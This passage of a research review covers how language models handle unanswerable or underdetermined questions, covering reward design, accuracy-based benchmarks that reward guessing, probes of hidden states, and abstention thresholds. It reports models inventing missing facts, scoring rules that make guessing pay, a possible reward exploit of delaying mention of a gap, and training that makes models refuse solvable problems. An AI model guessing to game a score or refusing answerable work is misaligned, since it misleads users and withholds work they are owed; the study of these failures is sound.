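Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. They had OpenAI's o3-mini remove a fact, blur a condition or make a similar change. In one original problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting with 1, the average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The altered version leaves out "starting with 1".

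That one omission makes the problem underdetermined. The numbers could run from 1 to 69 with 7 erased, or from 27 to 44 with 37 erased, and both give the right average. The model with ordinary training assumed without basis that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. The model whose training included unanswerable problems listed the first number and the length of the list as unknown and answered "I don't know".

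The table compares ordinary training with the 10% mixture. The last column averages the published accuracies on five sets of solvable problems.

| Model | Refused incomplete word problems | Refused unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on solvable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 53% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 53% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 34% → 32% |
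| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 49% → 47% |

Training on unanswerable problems lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points on average, and by up to 10 points on one small set of competition problems. The smallest model's behavior hardly changed until 30% of its training problems were unanswerable.

When 10% of the training problems are unanswerable, the reward makes it a poor strategy to refuse more often without telling the two kinds of problem apart. Let u be the share of unanswerable problems and a the model's accuracy on the others. Refusing everything gives an average reward of u per problem, and answering everything gives (1 − u)a. At u = 0.10, a model that solves half of the solvable problems averages 0.10 by refusing everything and 0.45 by answering everything. It gains from refusing only if it refuses mostly unanswerable problems. Above u = 1/3, however, refusing everything gives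 this model a higher reward than answering everything. That fits the larger accuracy losses when half of the training problems were unanswerable. Qwen2.5-7B fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama from 36% to 25%.

The result on factual questions is harder to interpret because the tests include no answerable ones. Shi and colleagues take the result as a sign that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, since no factual questions appeared in the training set. But a model that refused 99% of the unanswerable questions might also refuse to name the capital of France, because that question looks nothing like the mathematics on which it learned to answer. The mathematics tests do include answerable problems, although accuracy alone doesn't reveal unjustified refusals of problems that the model would have got wrong anyway.

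Two of the researchers checked a sample of the training problems and found that o3-mini had made a valid unanswerable problem about 87% of the time. Some of the rest still had an answer, so training rewarded the model for refusing to give it.

### Rewarding a model for stopping

Tsvilodub and colleagues noticed that reasoning models usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then kept going. They therefore designed a reward that takes the wasted reasoning into account:

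reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first one that mentions missing information. The correct response to an unanswerable question is to abstain. Suppose a model first mentions the missing information in sentence 10. If it continues to sentence 40 and then abstains, its reward is 1 − 0.5 × 30/40, or about 0.63. If it abstains after sentence 12, its reward is about 0.92. If it continues to sentence 40 and then makes up an answer, its reward is about 0.13.

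A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later, which makes k larger. The researchers checked for this and found that the models mostly shortened their reasoning instead.

They trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. On average, recall on unanswerable questions rose by about 15 or 18 points (the paper gives both 14.7% and 0.175), reasoning became 44% shorter, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. A simpler reward, which subtracted a little for every token over a minimum length, shortened the reasoning further but lowered accuracy by 9 points.

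A third version, which rewarded only correctness and ignored length, also raised recall but lowered accuracy by 2 points. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and abstaining counted as the correct response to them. So the efficiency term mainly shortened the reasoning, and much of the improvement in abstention apparently came from training on questions where abstaining was right. Rewarding only correct answers is compatible with good abstention if "this can't be answered" counts as a correct answer. The evidence is limited because the training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, and the models may have learned how those benchmarks phrase an incomplete question.

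### Why guessing pays

The best-known argument about incentives concerns tests as well as training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students who guess in an exam. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".
2. A guess with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p, which is never less than 0.
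3. A model that guesses when unsure therefore scores at least as well as an otherwise identical model that abstains.
4. Developers choose training methods and models partly by their test scores.
5. Development therefore favours models that guess.

The first three steps are hard to dispute for tests of this kind. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but its scale may still score an honest "I don't know" below a fair response with factual errors.

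Step 4 is an empirical claim about how companies work, and it is the hardest step for outsiders to check. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can produce the same result more directly, because the scoring rule is the training signal.

Kalai and colleagues propose to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. The model reads that it should answer only if it is more than t confident, since a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Answering then has a positive expected score when

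p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so the penalty makes answering worthwhile only above the stated confidence.

Take a model that is 60% sure of the year in which a bridge opened:

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 | Answer |
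| 0.75 | 3 | 0.60 − 1.20 = −0.60 | Abstain |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.60 − 3.60 = −3.00 | Abstain |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2. The second row is the net score that Artificial Analysis uses for AA-Omniscience. India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT have used similar penalties.

A newer version of the argument, published in *Nature* in April 2026, adds experiments. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave two OpenAI models 4,326 short factual questions, first without a scoring rule and then with an instruction to make their best guess:

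| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without a rule, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, even though it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini scores slightly higher. Guessing on about another 62% of the questions raised its accuracy by only 5.8 points, so fewer than one in ten of those guesses added a correct answer. GPT-5-mini was mostly right to decline those questions originally, but declining them lowered its accuracy score.

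Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but lowered the accuracy of all four models, from 71% to 61% for Gemini, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard improved every model's score.

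Stating the penalty was not enough to make the models cautious. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. The effect of a penalty depends on the model's estimate of its chance of being right, and these estimates were far too high.

### Where "Unknown" is a correct answer

The argument assumes that abstaining always scores 0. This is true for a question such as "Which cabin is Carla in?" on a test where every question supposedly has an answer. The assumption is false for FOLIO, where "Unknown" is the correct label for about a third of the conclusions and earns full marks on those. Kalai and colleagues mention that the bias test BBQ also includes such an answer among its options.

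On a three-way test, accuracy scoring favours whichever label the model considers most probable. Here are two invented cases:

| The model's estimate | True | False | Open | Best answer for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It finds nothing in the premises about Carla | 10% | 20% | 70% | Unknown |
| It suspects that a hard puzzle has a proof but can't find one | 45% | 35% | 20% | True |

In the first case, calling the claim false would lower the expected score from 0.70 to 0.20, so the scoring rule gives a model no reason to collapse an open claim into true or false. In the second case, accuracy scoring does discourage using "Unknown" to mean "I can't tell". The model has no honest way to decline to answer, because "Unknown" would mean that the premises don't settle the claim, which the model rates as unlikely.

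The argument is therefore a better explanation of why models fail to abstain than of why they fail to choose neutral labels. It accounts well for a model that invents a cabin number, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o misses 41% of the underdetermined claims in FOLIO, or why smaller models call "The hearts were red" false when three of five hearts are red.

It could still apply indirectly. If the *training* problems all have definite answers, "Unknown" is never rewarded during training, even if a later test would give credit for it. The models trained by Shi and colleagues stopped saying "I don't know" even though they were invited to say it in every prompt. A tendency that strong might carry over to questions where "Unknown" is a listed label, but Shi and colleagues did not test three-way inference, so this remains a plausible guess.

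### Objections

The scoring argument would not apply to a model that was always right, because it would never need to guess. But OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions have no answer regardless of a model's size or reasoning ability. Better models will therefore not make the scoring argument irrelevant for those questions. The point is weaker for obscure facts, which a model with a good search tool may be able to look up.

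A more serious difficulty is that the weakness appears before any reward is applied. The Llama base models abstained on fewer than half of the unanswerable questions, and large base Gemma models misused "Unknown" about as often as their tuned versions did. Kalai and colleagues explain errors that begin in pretraining separately. A base model can't infer an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, they expect it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. On their account, scoring explains why such errors survive later training. But this explanation covers facts that a model has failed to learn. The premises leave Carla's whereabouts open, and more repetition in the training text wouldn't change that.

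Some models make the opposite error. The commercial models that Ling and colleagues tested answered "Unknown" to about a third of logic claims that could be shown to be true or false, although their developers very probably used rewards for correct answers. This should not happen if such rewards simply suppressed "Unknown" answers, so the effect must depend on which problems the developers reward and on whether a prompt presents "Unknown" as a normal answer.

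Kalai and colleagues also concede that people seldom state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question, so a model that behaves well under a stated rule may still guess in ordinary use. Someone has to decide how cautious the model should be by default, and a question about a lift's load limit calls for more caution than one in a pub quiz.

### Changing the reward and the grade

If models collapse these answers because training includes too few problems whose correct answer is "cannot be determined", developers can add some. The break-even calculation suggests keeping their share well below the point where always giving that answer earns more reward than trying to solve each problem, or at least checking whether the model has started doing so. Using pairs of problems that differ only in one missing fact would make it harder for a model to succeed by recognising a problem's style.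 The Tülu results suggest including such pairs in instruction tuning too, since the decline on underspecified contexts began there.

A different remedy gives partial credit for "I don't know" on every problem, solvable or not. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" earns t, answering is worthwhile only when the probability p of being correct is greater than t, the same threshold that the penalty produces. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate credit reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Too much credit could stall learning, because a model that solves 30% of its problems and earns 0.5 for each "I don't know" scores best by declining most of them, which leaves it few attempts to learn from.

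Partial credit teaches a model to decline when it is unlikely to answer correctly, which is appropriate when it has forgotten a date or can't find a proof. Open problems teach it to check whether the information settles the question. A model trained only with partial credit might decline to say that Carla is on the ferry merely because its confidence is low, and start saying she is as it grew more confident.

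Graders can separate undetermined claims from a model's own uncertainty by adding a fourth response, "I can't tell", which would score 0, to three-way tests. "Unknown" would then mean that the premises leave the claim open and, like "True" and "False", would score 1 if correct and incur the penalty if wrong. With a penalty of 1, the model that assigns a high probability to an undiscovered proof would have an expected score of 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 for "True" and 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60 for "Unknown", so "I can't tell" would be its best answer. For Carla, "Unknown" would still have an expected score of 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40.

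## Whether models register that a question is open

When a model calls "Carla is aboard" false, its processing may not distinguish the claim from one that the premises rule out. Or its processing may register that the claim is open, and the model answers "False" anyway. A better prompt or reward can achieve much more in the second case. Researchers have looked for signs that models register open claims in their internal computations and in the reasoning they write before answering.

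### How researchers read internal states

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer produces a hidden state, a list of usually thousands of numbers, which the next layer takes as its input. After the last layer, a final step turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states. They might collect the states for 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions, then have a program look for weights w and a constant b such that

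w · h + b

is positive for most of the unanswerable questions and negative for most of the answerable ones. Here h is the hidden state, and w · h means multiplying each of its numbers by a weight and adding up the results. If the formula also works on new questions, the hidden states contain information that goes with answerability.

But the model may not use that information. The probe may also rely on another difference between the two sets of questions, such as how people phrased the unanswerable ones. To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to alter the hidden states and see whether its answers change.

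A logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's final step to an earlier layer's hidden state, which shows what word the model would favour if it stopped there. If "Unknown" becomes probable only in the last layers, the earlier layers may not have registered that the claim is open, or they may have encoded that information in a form the final step can't decode. A late rise in "Unknown" also doesn't prove that the model favoured "True" earlier.

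### Answerability in models that answered anyway

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on three instruction-tuned models with 11 to 30 billion parameters. Each question came with a passage, and the questions came from three datasets: SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue. Natural Questions contains Google searches, which the researchers made unanswerable by supplying a different paragraph from the right article. MuSiQue questions require several facts, and the passages for the unanswerable versions lack at least one of them.

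The table shows how well the models' answers and the probes identified unanswerable questions, measured by F1. The ranges cover the three models. The last column gives the F1 score for calling every question unanswerable, calculated for this report from the sizes of the test sets.

| Dataset | Model's answers, ordinary prompt | Model's answers, prompt with a hint | Probe, ordinary prompt | Calling everything unanswerable |
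|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 37–46 | 85–92 | 83–90 | 67 |
| Natural Questions | 6–22 | 84–86 | 86–87 | 82 |
| MuSiQue | 7–17 | 54–75 | 76–78 | 57 |

With the ordinary prompt, the models tried to answer most of the unanswerable questions, but the probes could identify many of these questions from the hidden state at the first token of the reply. The probes beat always giving the same answer by a large margin on SQuAD and MuSiQue, but by only 4 to 6 points on Natural Questions.

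The hint specified what the models should reply if a question was unanswerable. It greatly improved their answers but hardly affected the probes, whose scores changed by about a point or less in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. So the hint seems mainly to have changed how the models used information they already had. It also lowered exact matches on answerable questions by about 7 points on average.

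To test whether the models used this information, Slobodkin and colleagues removed it from one model's hidden states at the first step of the reply, changing the states just enough that no linear probe could recover it. On SQuAD, the F1 score of the model's answers for unanswerable questions fell from 50 to 31. Exact matches on answerable questions also fell, from 87% to 82%, so the change affected more than abstention. The larger drop on unanswerable questions still suggests that the information had influenced whether the model abstained.

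Probes trained on one dataset also worked on the others, though less well, so they had learned more than that dataset's quirks. They may still have detected only a mismatch between question and passage. Qiu and colleagues' distinction between absent and insufficient evidence matters here because a passage can closely match a question without answering it.

### A probe with no place for "neither"

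Many researchers have used probes to find out whether a model treats a statement as true or false. Such a probe gives each statement a position on a single line, with "true" at one end and "false" at the other. If it turns positions into probabilities, they obey

P(true) + P(false) = 1

which leaves nothing for "neither". A statement about an unknown city might get 0.5, but so might any statement that the probe is bad at classifying. It might equally get 0.05, because a probe trained only on true and false statements has no examples to show where a third kind belongs.

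Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Their "neither" statements used invented names. To let older probes identify these, they found the score ranges typical of true and of false statements, and counted a statement as "neither" unless its score fell in exactly one of the two ranges.

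Most "neither" statements were still labeled true or false. The table compares an older type of probe with the models' answers to a multiple-choice prompt. All the statements are about invented cities, so the correct label is always "neither". The figures are the percentages labeled true, false and neither, in that order.

| Model | Model's own answers | Older probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 5 / 0 / 93 | 0 / 98 / 2 |
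| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 6 / 45 / 49 | 47 / 49 / 4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chat | 4 / 84 / 13 | 89 / 11 / 0 |
| Bio-Medical Llama 3 8B | 18 / 82 / 0 | 4 / 75 / 21 |

A collapse into two labels can come from the probe rather than the model. The base Gemma model nearly always answered "neither", while the probe labelled almost every statement "false". Llama 3.2 mostly answered "false", while the probe mostly gave "true". For Bio-Medical Llama, the probe labelled 75% of the statements "false" and the model also called most of them false, but given the mismatches in the other two models, this agreement is not enough to conclude that the model represents unknown claims as false.

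The base Gemma model also answered "neither" to about 40% of the true and false statements about real cities, so its 93% partly reflects a general tendency to give that answer.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore built a probe that classifies statements as true, false or "neither". They trained one classifier per class to separate its statements from all others, then combined the three scores into probabilities. Many older probes use only the last token of a statement, but this one uses every token because the crucial information may appear earlier, for instance at the name of the country.

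The probes' scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Probes trained only on word definitions scored between 0.78 and 0.96 on the city statements, depending on the model. The probe for Bio-Medical Llama scored 0.81, although the model itself never answered "neither" to these statements. Given the mix of statements, a classifier that never used the "neither" label could reach at most about 0.68, so the model's hidden states contained some sign of that class.

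It is less clear what this sign represents. All three datasets used invented names for their "neither" statements, so a probe could have transferred from one dataset to another just by detecting unfamiliar names. Such a probe would be useful for spotting gaps in a model's knowledge, but it wouldn't help with Carla, whose name is ordinary and whose whereabouts are open only because the premises don't settle them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also altered hidden states to test whether the models used what the probes had found. They found an effect for the "true" direction but did not run the test for "neither".

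### Reasoning that mentions the gap

Reasoning models give more direct evidence because they sometimes write that information is missing before they answer. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on the altered mathematics problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

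Models that failed to abstain either invented the missing detail and gave an answer, or kept reasoning until they ran out of space. On 284 human-checked problems, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B abstained correctly on 17%, made up an answer to 28% and never finished on 55%. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 47%, 17% and 36%. Most of the failures to abstain in these two small models were therefore unfinished responses.

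The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the endless attempts, the model gave a correct "I don't know" at one or more of these points, though a long attempt offers many chances to do so. When asked to explain why the problem was unanswerable, the models often did so correctly, but the request itself told them that it was unanswerable. In failed attempts, the models said "I don't know" at fewer of the stopping points and with lower confidence than in successful ones. So they had often found some evidence that the problem was open, but it was weaker or less stable than when they abstained.

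Linear probes distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems more accurately as the reasoning went on, and most were more than 80% accurate by the end. This adds less evidence than it seems to, because a model that has just written "the operation isn't defined" will have hidden states that reflect those words.

Liu and colleagues used the probes to decide when to intervene. If a probe rated a problem as probably unanswerable, a program cut the reasoning short and inserted an instruction not to assume anything and to answer "I don't know" if a value was missing. Correct abstention rose from 17% to 61% for the Llama model and from 54% to 78% for Qwen3 14B, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by 1 to 2 points. Cutting the reasoning short without the instruction helped the Llama model much less. It abstained on only 26% of unanswerable problems and made up more answers than it did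 with no intervention.

### How often models note the gap and answer anyway

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, found that the closed and open models they compared abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of underspecified questions, although the models did well on solvable ones. The researchers call these frontier models, but the lowest figure matches that of DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 14B, a fairly small open model.

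For two open models, they had another model read the reasoning and judge whether it mentioned that information was missing. The questions included incomplete mathematics problems and medical cases. In a manual check of 200 replies that abstained, the reasoning had mentioned the gap every time, so the published rates can be split into three groups:

| Underspecified questions | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 14B | Qwen3 30B Thinking |
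|---|---|---|
| Noted the gap and abstained | 19% | 21% |
| Noted the gap but did not abstain | 27% | 32% |
| Never noted the gap | 55% | 47% |

In more than a quarter of cases, the reasoning included the observation that something was missing, but the final answer did not reflect it. More often, the models did not write that anything was missing, which accounts for about two thirds of DeepSeek's failures and three fifths of Qwen's. A remedy that only made models' answers consistent with their reasoning would not fix these failures.

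Gu and colleagues propose a training method called Judge-Then-Solve. The model must first list what the question provides and what it asks for, check whether anything is missing, and write "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it writes "unanswerable", it must stop reasoning and abstain. In one example, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices, and the model is asked how many are left. The answer depends on how many slices the pizza had, since three are left if it had 12 and eight if it had 24. The trained model writes that the total is missing and stops.

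Training began with 1,091 worked examples and continued with reinforcement learning. The reward had four parts:

- 1 point for following the format
- 1 point if the reply matched the model's own judgment
- 1 point for correctly abstaining or solving the problem, 0 for a wrong answer, and −1 for abstaining on a solvable problem
- up to 0.1 points more or less for length, applied only to failures

Models received no reward for the result when they answered an underspecified question, which removes the incentive to guess that comes from training only on solvable problems. The table compares the trained models with the original models, and with the original models when prompted to check for missing information first.

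| Model and method | Noted the gap | Abstained | Solvable questions answered | Solvable questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, original | 45% | 19% | 100% | 92% |
| DeepSeek, prompt | 57% | 53% | 100% | 89% |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 89% | 89% | 92% | 87% |
| Qwen3, original | 53% | 21% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3, prompt | 73% | 66% | 99% | 94% |
| Qwen3, Judge-Then-Solve | 73% | 72% | 95% | 93% |

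After training, the models abstained in more than 99% of the cases where they had noted a gap. This is almost automatic, because the format does not allow a model to continue once it has written "unanswerable". How often a model writes "unanswerable" is more informative. For DeepSeek, training raised that rate well above what the prompt achieved, but for Qwen it did not change it. In both models, the prompt alone removed most of the difference between how often they noted a gap and how often they abstained.

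The trained models also declined 5% to 8% of the solvable questions, which the original models had always answered. Gu and colleagues consider this acceptable where an unsupported answer can do more harm than an unnecessary refusal, as in medicine.

### "Unknown" after reasoning about a settled claim

Ling and colleagues report what looks like the opposite error, in which their models often answered "Unknown" to claims that the premises settled. The researchers argue that the reasoning had preserved the correct answer until a late step replaced it.

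To test this, they used a small classifier trained for natural language inference to label each piece of reasoning as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. Across all 500 claims per model and dataset, adding the "Unknown" option raised the classifier's error rate only from 34.4% to 37.0%, while the models' accuracy fell by about 20 points. The reasoning seemed to change much less than the answers.

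The cases that ended in "Unknown" give weaker support. The classifier found the correct label in 40.6% of them, the opposite label in 37.4%, and no clear verdict in the remaining 22%. Among the texts that seemed to favour true or false, only 52% favoured the correct one, which is not statistically better than chance. Ling and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on the rerun without "Unknown", where the models got about 66% of these claims right, including lucky guesses.

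The reasoning on these claims was also worse. When the same models had only "True" and "False" to choose from, 58% of the clear verdicts in their reasoning were correct. So the extra option changed the reasoning as well as the final label, for example by leading a model to stop looking for a proof.

The researchers then used a logit lens on three versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model with 33 layers. Adding "Unknown" to the prompt made the word more probable mainly in the last eight layers. At the final layer, its log-probability rose by 11.7 in the instruction-tuned version, 5.4 in the base model and 0.6 in a version trained from the base model by reinforcement learning alone. The large rise in the instruction-tuned version fits the view that instruction tuning teaches models to use the option when the prompt includes it.

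This result is much weaker evidence that a late step overrules a correct answer. Any word that a prompt adds to the list of permitted answers should rise somewhat. The models also had to answer in one word, so they wrote no reasoning that could be overruled. Ling and colleagues did not look for "True" or "False" in the middle layers. They infer from the late rise of "Unknown" and from the rerun that the correct answer was there, and they name a direct test as the next step.

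### How far one account covers both errors

The studies don't establish that models reach one verdict in their reasoning and a separate step then writes another, though that would explain both errors. A model that notes the missing size of the pizza and then answers "three" has typically made its error during the reasoning, by assuming a size that leads to "three". Likewise, GPT-5.4-nano answered "Unknown" about Kendra because its reasoning had missed part of the proof.

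The evidence better fits a weaker account, in which a model's verdict depends both on what it has detected about the question and on which answers the prompt and the training have made acceptable. The hint in the 2023 experiments changed the models' answers far more than it changed what probes could read from their hidden states. With the prompt to check for missing information, models abstained in over 90% of the cases where they noted a gap, up from about 40%. Adding "Unknown" to the options led models to choose it even for some claims that the premises settled. In signal detection terms, all three changes moved the threshold for answering "cannot be determined", though the last two also affected the reasoning.

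This account leaves many errors unexplained. In about half of the underspecified questions, the reasoning never mentioned the gap, and Ling and colleagues' models probably couldn't solve about two thirds of the claims they called "Unknown". Those failures come from not noticing the gap or not finding the answer, and a better threshold would only trade one error for another. The probes covered reading comprehension, invented names and incomplete mathematics problems, so they don't show whether a model that calls "Carla is aboard" false has any internal sign that the premises don't settle it.

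A definite verdict is poor evidence that a model found the information complete. In their reasoning, the two original models tested by Gu and colleagues mentioned missing information for 45% to 53% of the underspecified questions, but their final answers revealed it for only 19% to 21%. Checking the reasoning as well would still miss about half of these questions, and its value also depends on how often a model reports missing information when none is missing.

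An "Unknown" answer is harder to check this way, because when it is mistaken, the reasoning behind it points to the wrong answer almost as often as to the right one. Asking again without the "Unknown" option doesn't settle the matter either, because if the claim really is open, the model has to give a verdict the premises don't support.

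## Reporting uncertainty honestly

A harbour clerk might report that he is sure the records don't settle where Carla is. He might also report that the records seem to place Ana aboard, but that he read them in a hurry. Each report gives a verdict on what the evidence settles and the clerk's confidence in that verdict. A one-word answer from a model gives at most the verdict, and "Unknown" may mean either that the evidence leaves the question open or that the model is unsure of its verdict.

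Suppose a model reads a patient's file and judges the claim "This patient has had a tetanus booster in the last ten years". The file mentions a booster, but the handwritten date is hard to read. The model assigns a probability of 0.55 that the file establishes the claim, 0.35 that it leaves the claim open, and 0.10 that it rules the claim out. "True" is the most probable label, but by the model's own estimate it has a 45% chance of being wrong. A reader who sees only "True" can't distinguish this case from one where the model is 99% sure.

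The probability that the patient had the booster can be higher than 0.55, because the patient may have had one even if the file leaves the claim open. If half the patients with such open files have had the booster, the probability is 0.55 + 0.35/2, or about 0.73. In Carla's case, a model could assign 99% probability to the premises leaving open whether she is on the ferry, and 50% to her being on it. If it reported only the 50%, readers couldn't tell that it had correctly identified the claim as open.

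### Choosing a label when errors have different costs

A user who needs a single label can choose the one with the lowest expected loss, which is the probability that the label is wrong multiplied by the loss from that error. The table shows this calculation for the booster under three sets of invented losses.

| Cost of a wrong True / Unknown / False | Expected cost of True | Expected cost of Unknown | Expected cost of False | Cheapest label |
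|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.90 | True |
| 3 / 1 / 1 | 1.35 | 0.65 | 0.90 | Unknown |
| 3 / 1 / 0.5 | 1.35 | 0.65 | 0.45 | False |

"True" is the best answer when all errors are equally bad. But a wrong "True" could leave a patient unprotected, while a wrong "Unknown" only leads to an unnecessary phone call. "Unknown" becomes the better answer once a wrong "True" is more than 0.65/0.45, or about 1.4, times as bad as a wrong "Unknown".

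In the last row, an unneeded booster does little harm, so treating the patient as unvaccinated has the least expected harm. That may be a sensible decision, but reporting "False" would be dishonest, because the model gives only a 10% probability that the file rules the claim out. If the model reports all three probabilities, people who know how much harm each mistake would do can make the decision.

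The model can also decline to give any verdict. *Audit-of-Understanding* (2025) states the standard rule, which is to decline when the expected loss from declining is no higher than that of the best answer. In the first row, the model would pass the file to a nurse if the loss from doing so is less than 0.45. Declining shows that the model is too uncertain to answer, which is different from claiming, with "Unknown", that the file doesn't settle the question.

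Raising the penalty for errors can greatly reduce the number of questions a model answers. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026), a Llama model answered a question only if a cautious estimate of its probability of being right passed a threshold set by the penalty for an error. When the penalty for a wrong answer was half the reward for a right one, the model answered 54% of the questions in a conversational test, with 93% accuracy. When the penalty was four times the reward, it answered 16% and got them all right.

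Without such a rule, a model's label depends on a threshold that the user can't see. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that Google's Gemma 27B was as likely to answer as to abstain when its confidence was 38.6%. Its answers could therefore mislead anyone who assumed it answered only when it was probably right.

### How far to trust the stated confidence

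Expected costs are accurate only if the probabilities used to calculate them are accurate. *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026) finds that the confidence models state when checking claims is numerically inaccurate but still informative. When one verdict is correct and another is incorrect, the correct one has the higher stated confidence about 69% of the time.

Of the three verdicts, "not enough info" may be the hardest to judge by the probability a model gives it. *Veri-R1* (2025) reports that small Qwen and Llama models were right more often when they gave "support" or "refute" a higher probability, but that a higher probability for "not enough info" did not consistently mean greater accuracy.

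Models also make poor use of the confidence they state. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that they would earn 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties. The researchers then had a program discard every answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. On a test of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. GPT-5-nano's rose from −0.69 to almost 0 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten scores stayed below 0, the score for declining every question, because the program couldn't correct stated confidence that was far too high.

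*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows that a high abstention rate can be misleading. The experiments gave 12 versions of small open models questions that had answers, with a prompt telling them to answer only if their probability of being correct was above a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. The models abstained because the prompt offered "I abstain" as a reply, and the threshold had almost no effect.

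Moon also told models the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it. Their decisions still barely changed with the threshold, so poor estimates of their own accuracy can't be the whole explanation. Applying a 50% threshold outside the model worked better, after Moon had adjusted the confidence scores using questions from the same test. But when Moon adjusted the scores on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, applying a 75% threshold outside the model did worse than offering "I abstain" as an option.

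### Asking about a claim and its negation

A user who doesn't know the right answer can still check a verdict by asking about both the claim and its negation. If the premises are consistent, either one should be labeled True and the other False, or both should be labeled Unknown. Any other pair of labels contains at least one mistake. For example, a model that answers "False" to both "Carla is aboard" and "Carla is not aboard" has probably treated "not shown to be true" as false. Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a model choosing labels at random would pass a third of the time.

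The negation has to be exact. "None of the patients improved" is not the negation of "All the patients improved", since both are false if three of five improved. Wording can also sway the answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) notes that "Is it not probable that ...?" can seem to invite a "yes", so it uses matching openings such as "Is it true that" and "Is it false that". Some models also handle negative answers badly. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts fell to about chance when "No" or "False" was the word for a correct answer, while Qwen 2.5 14B did much better. A model may therefore fail the test because it has trouble with negation, and the failure is then little evidence about the claim.

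Huang and colleagues turned the test into a method for choosing the final label, which works as follows:

1. The model labels the claim and its negation separately. If one is True and the other False, the method accepts the claim's label.
2. If either label is Unknown, the model reconsiders it. It may keep Unknown only if a specific fact is missing, which it must name.
3. If only one of the two labels is now definite, the method works out the claim's label from that one.
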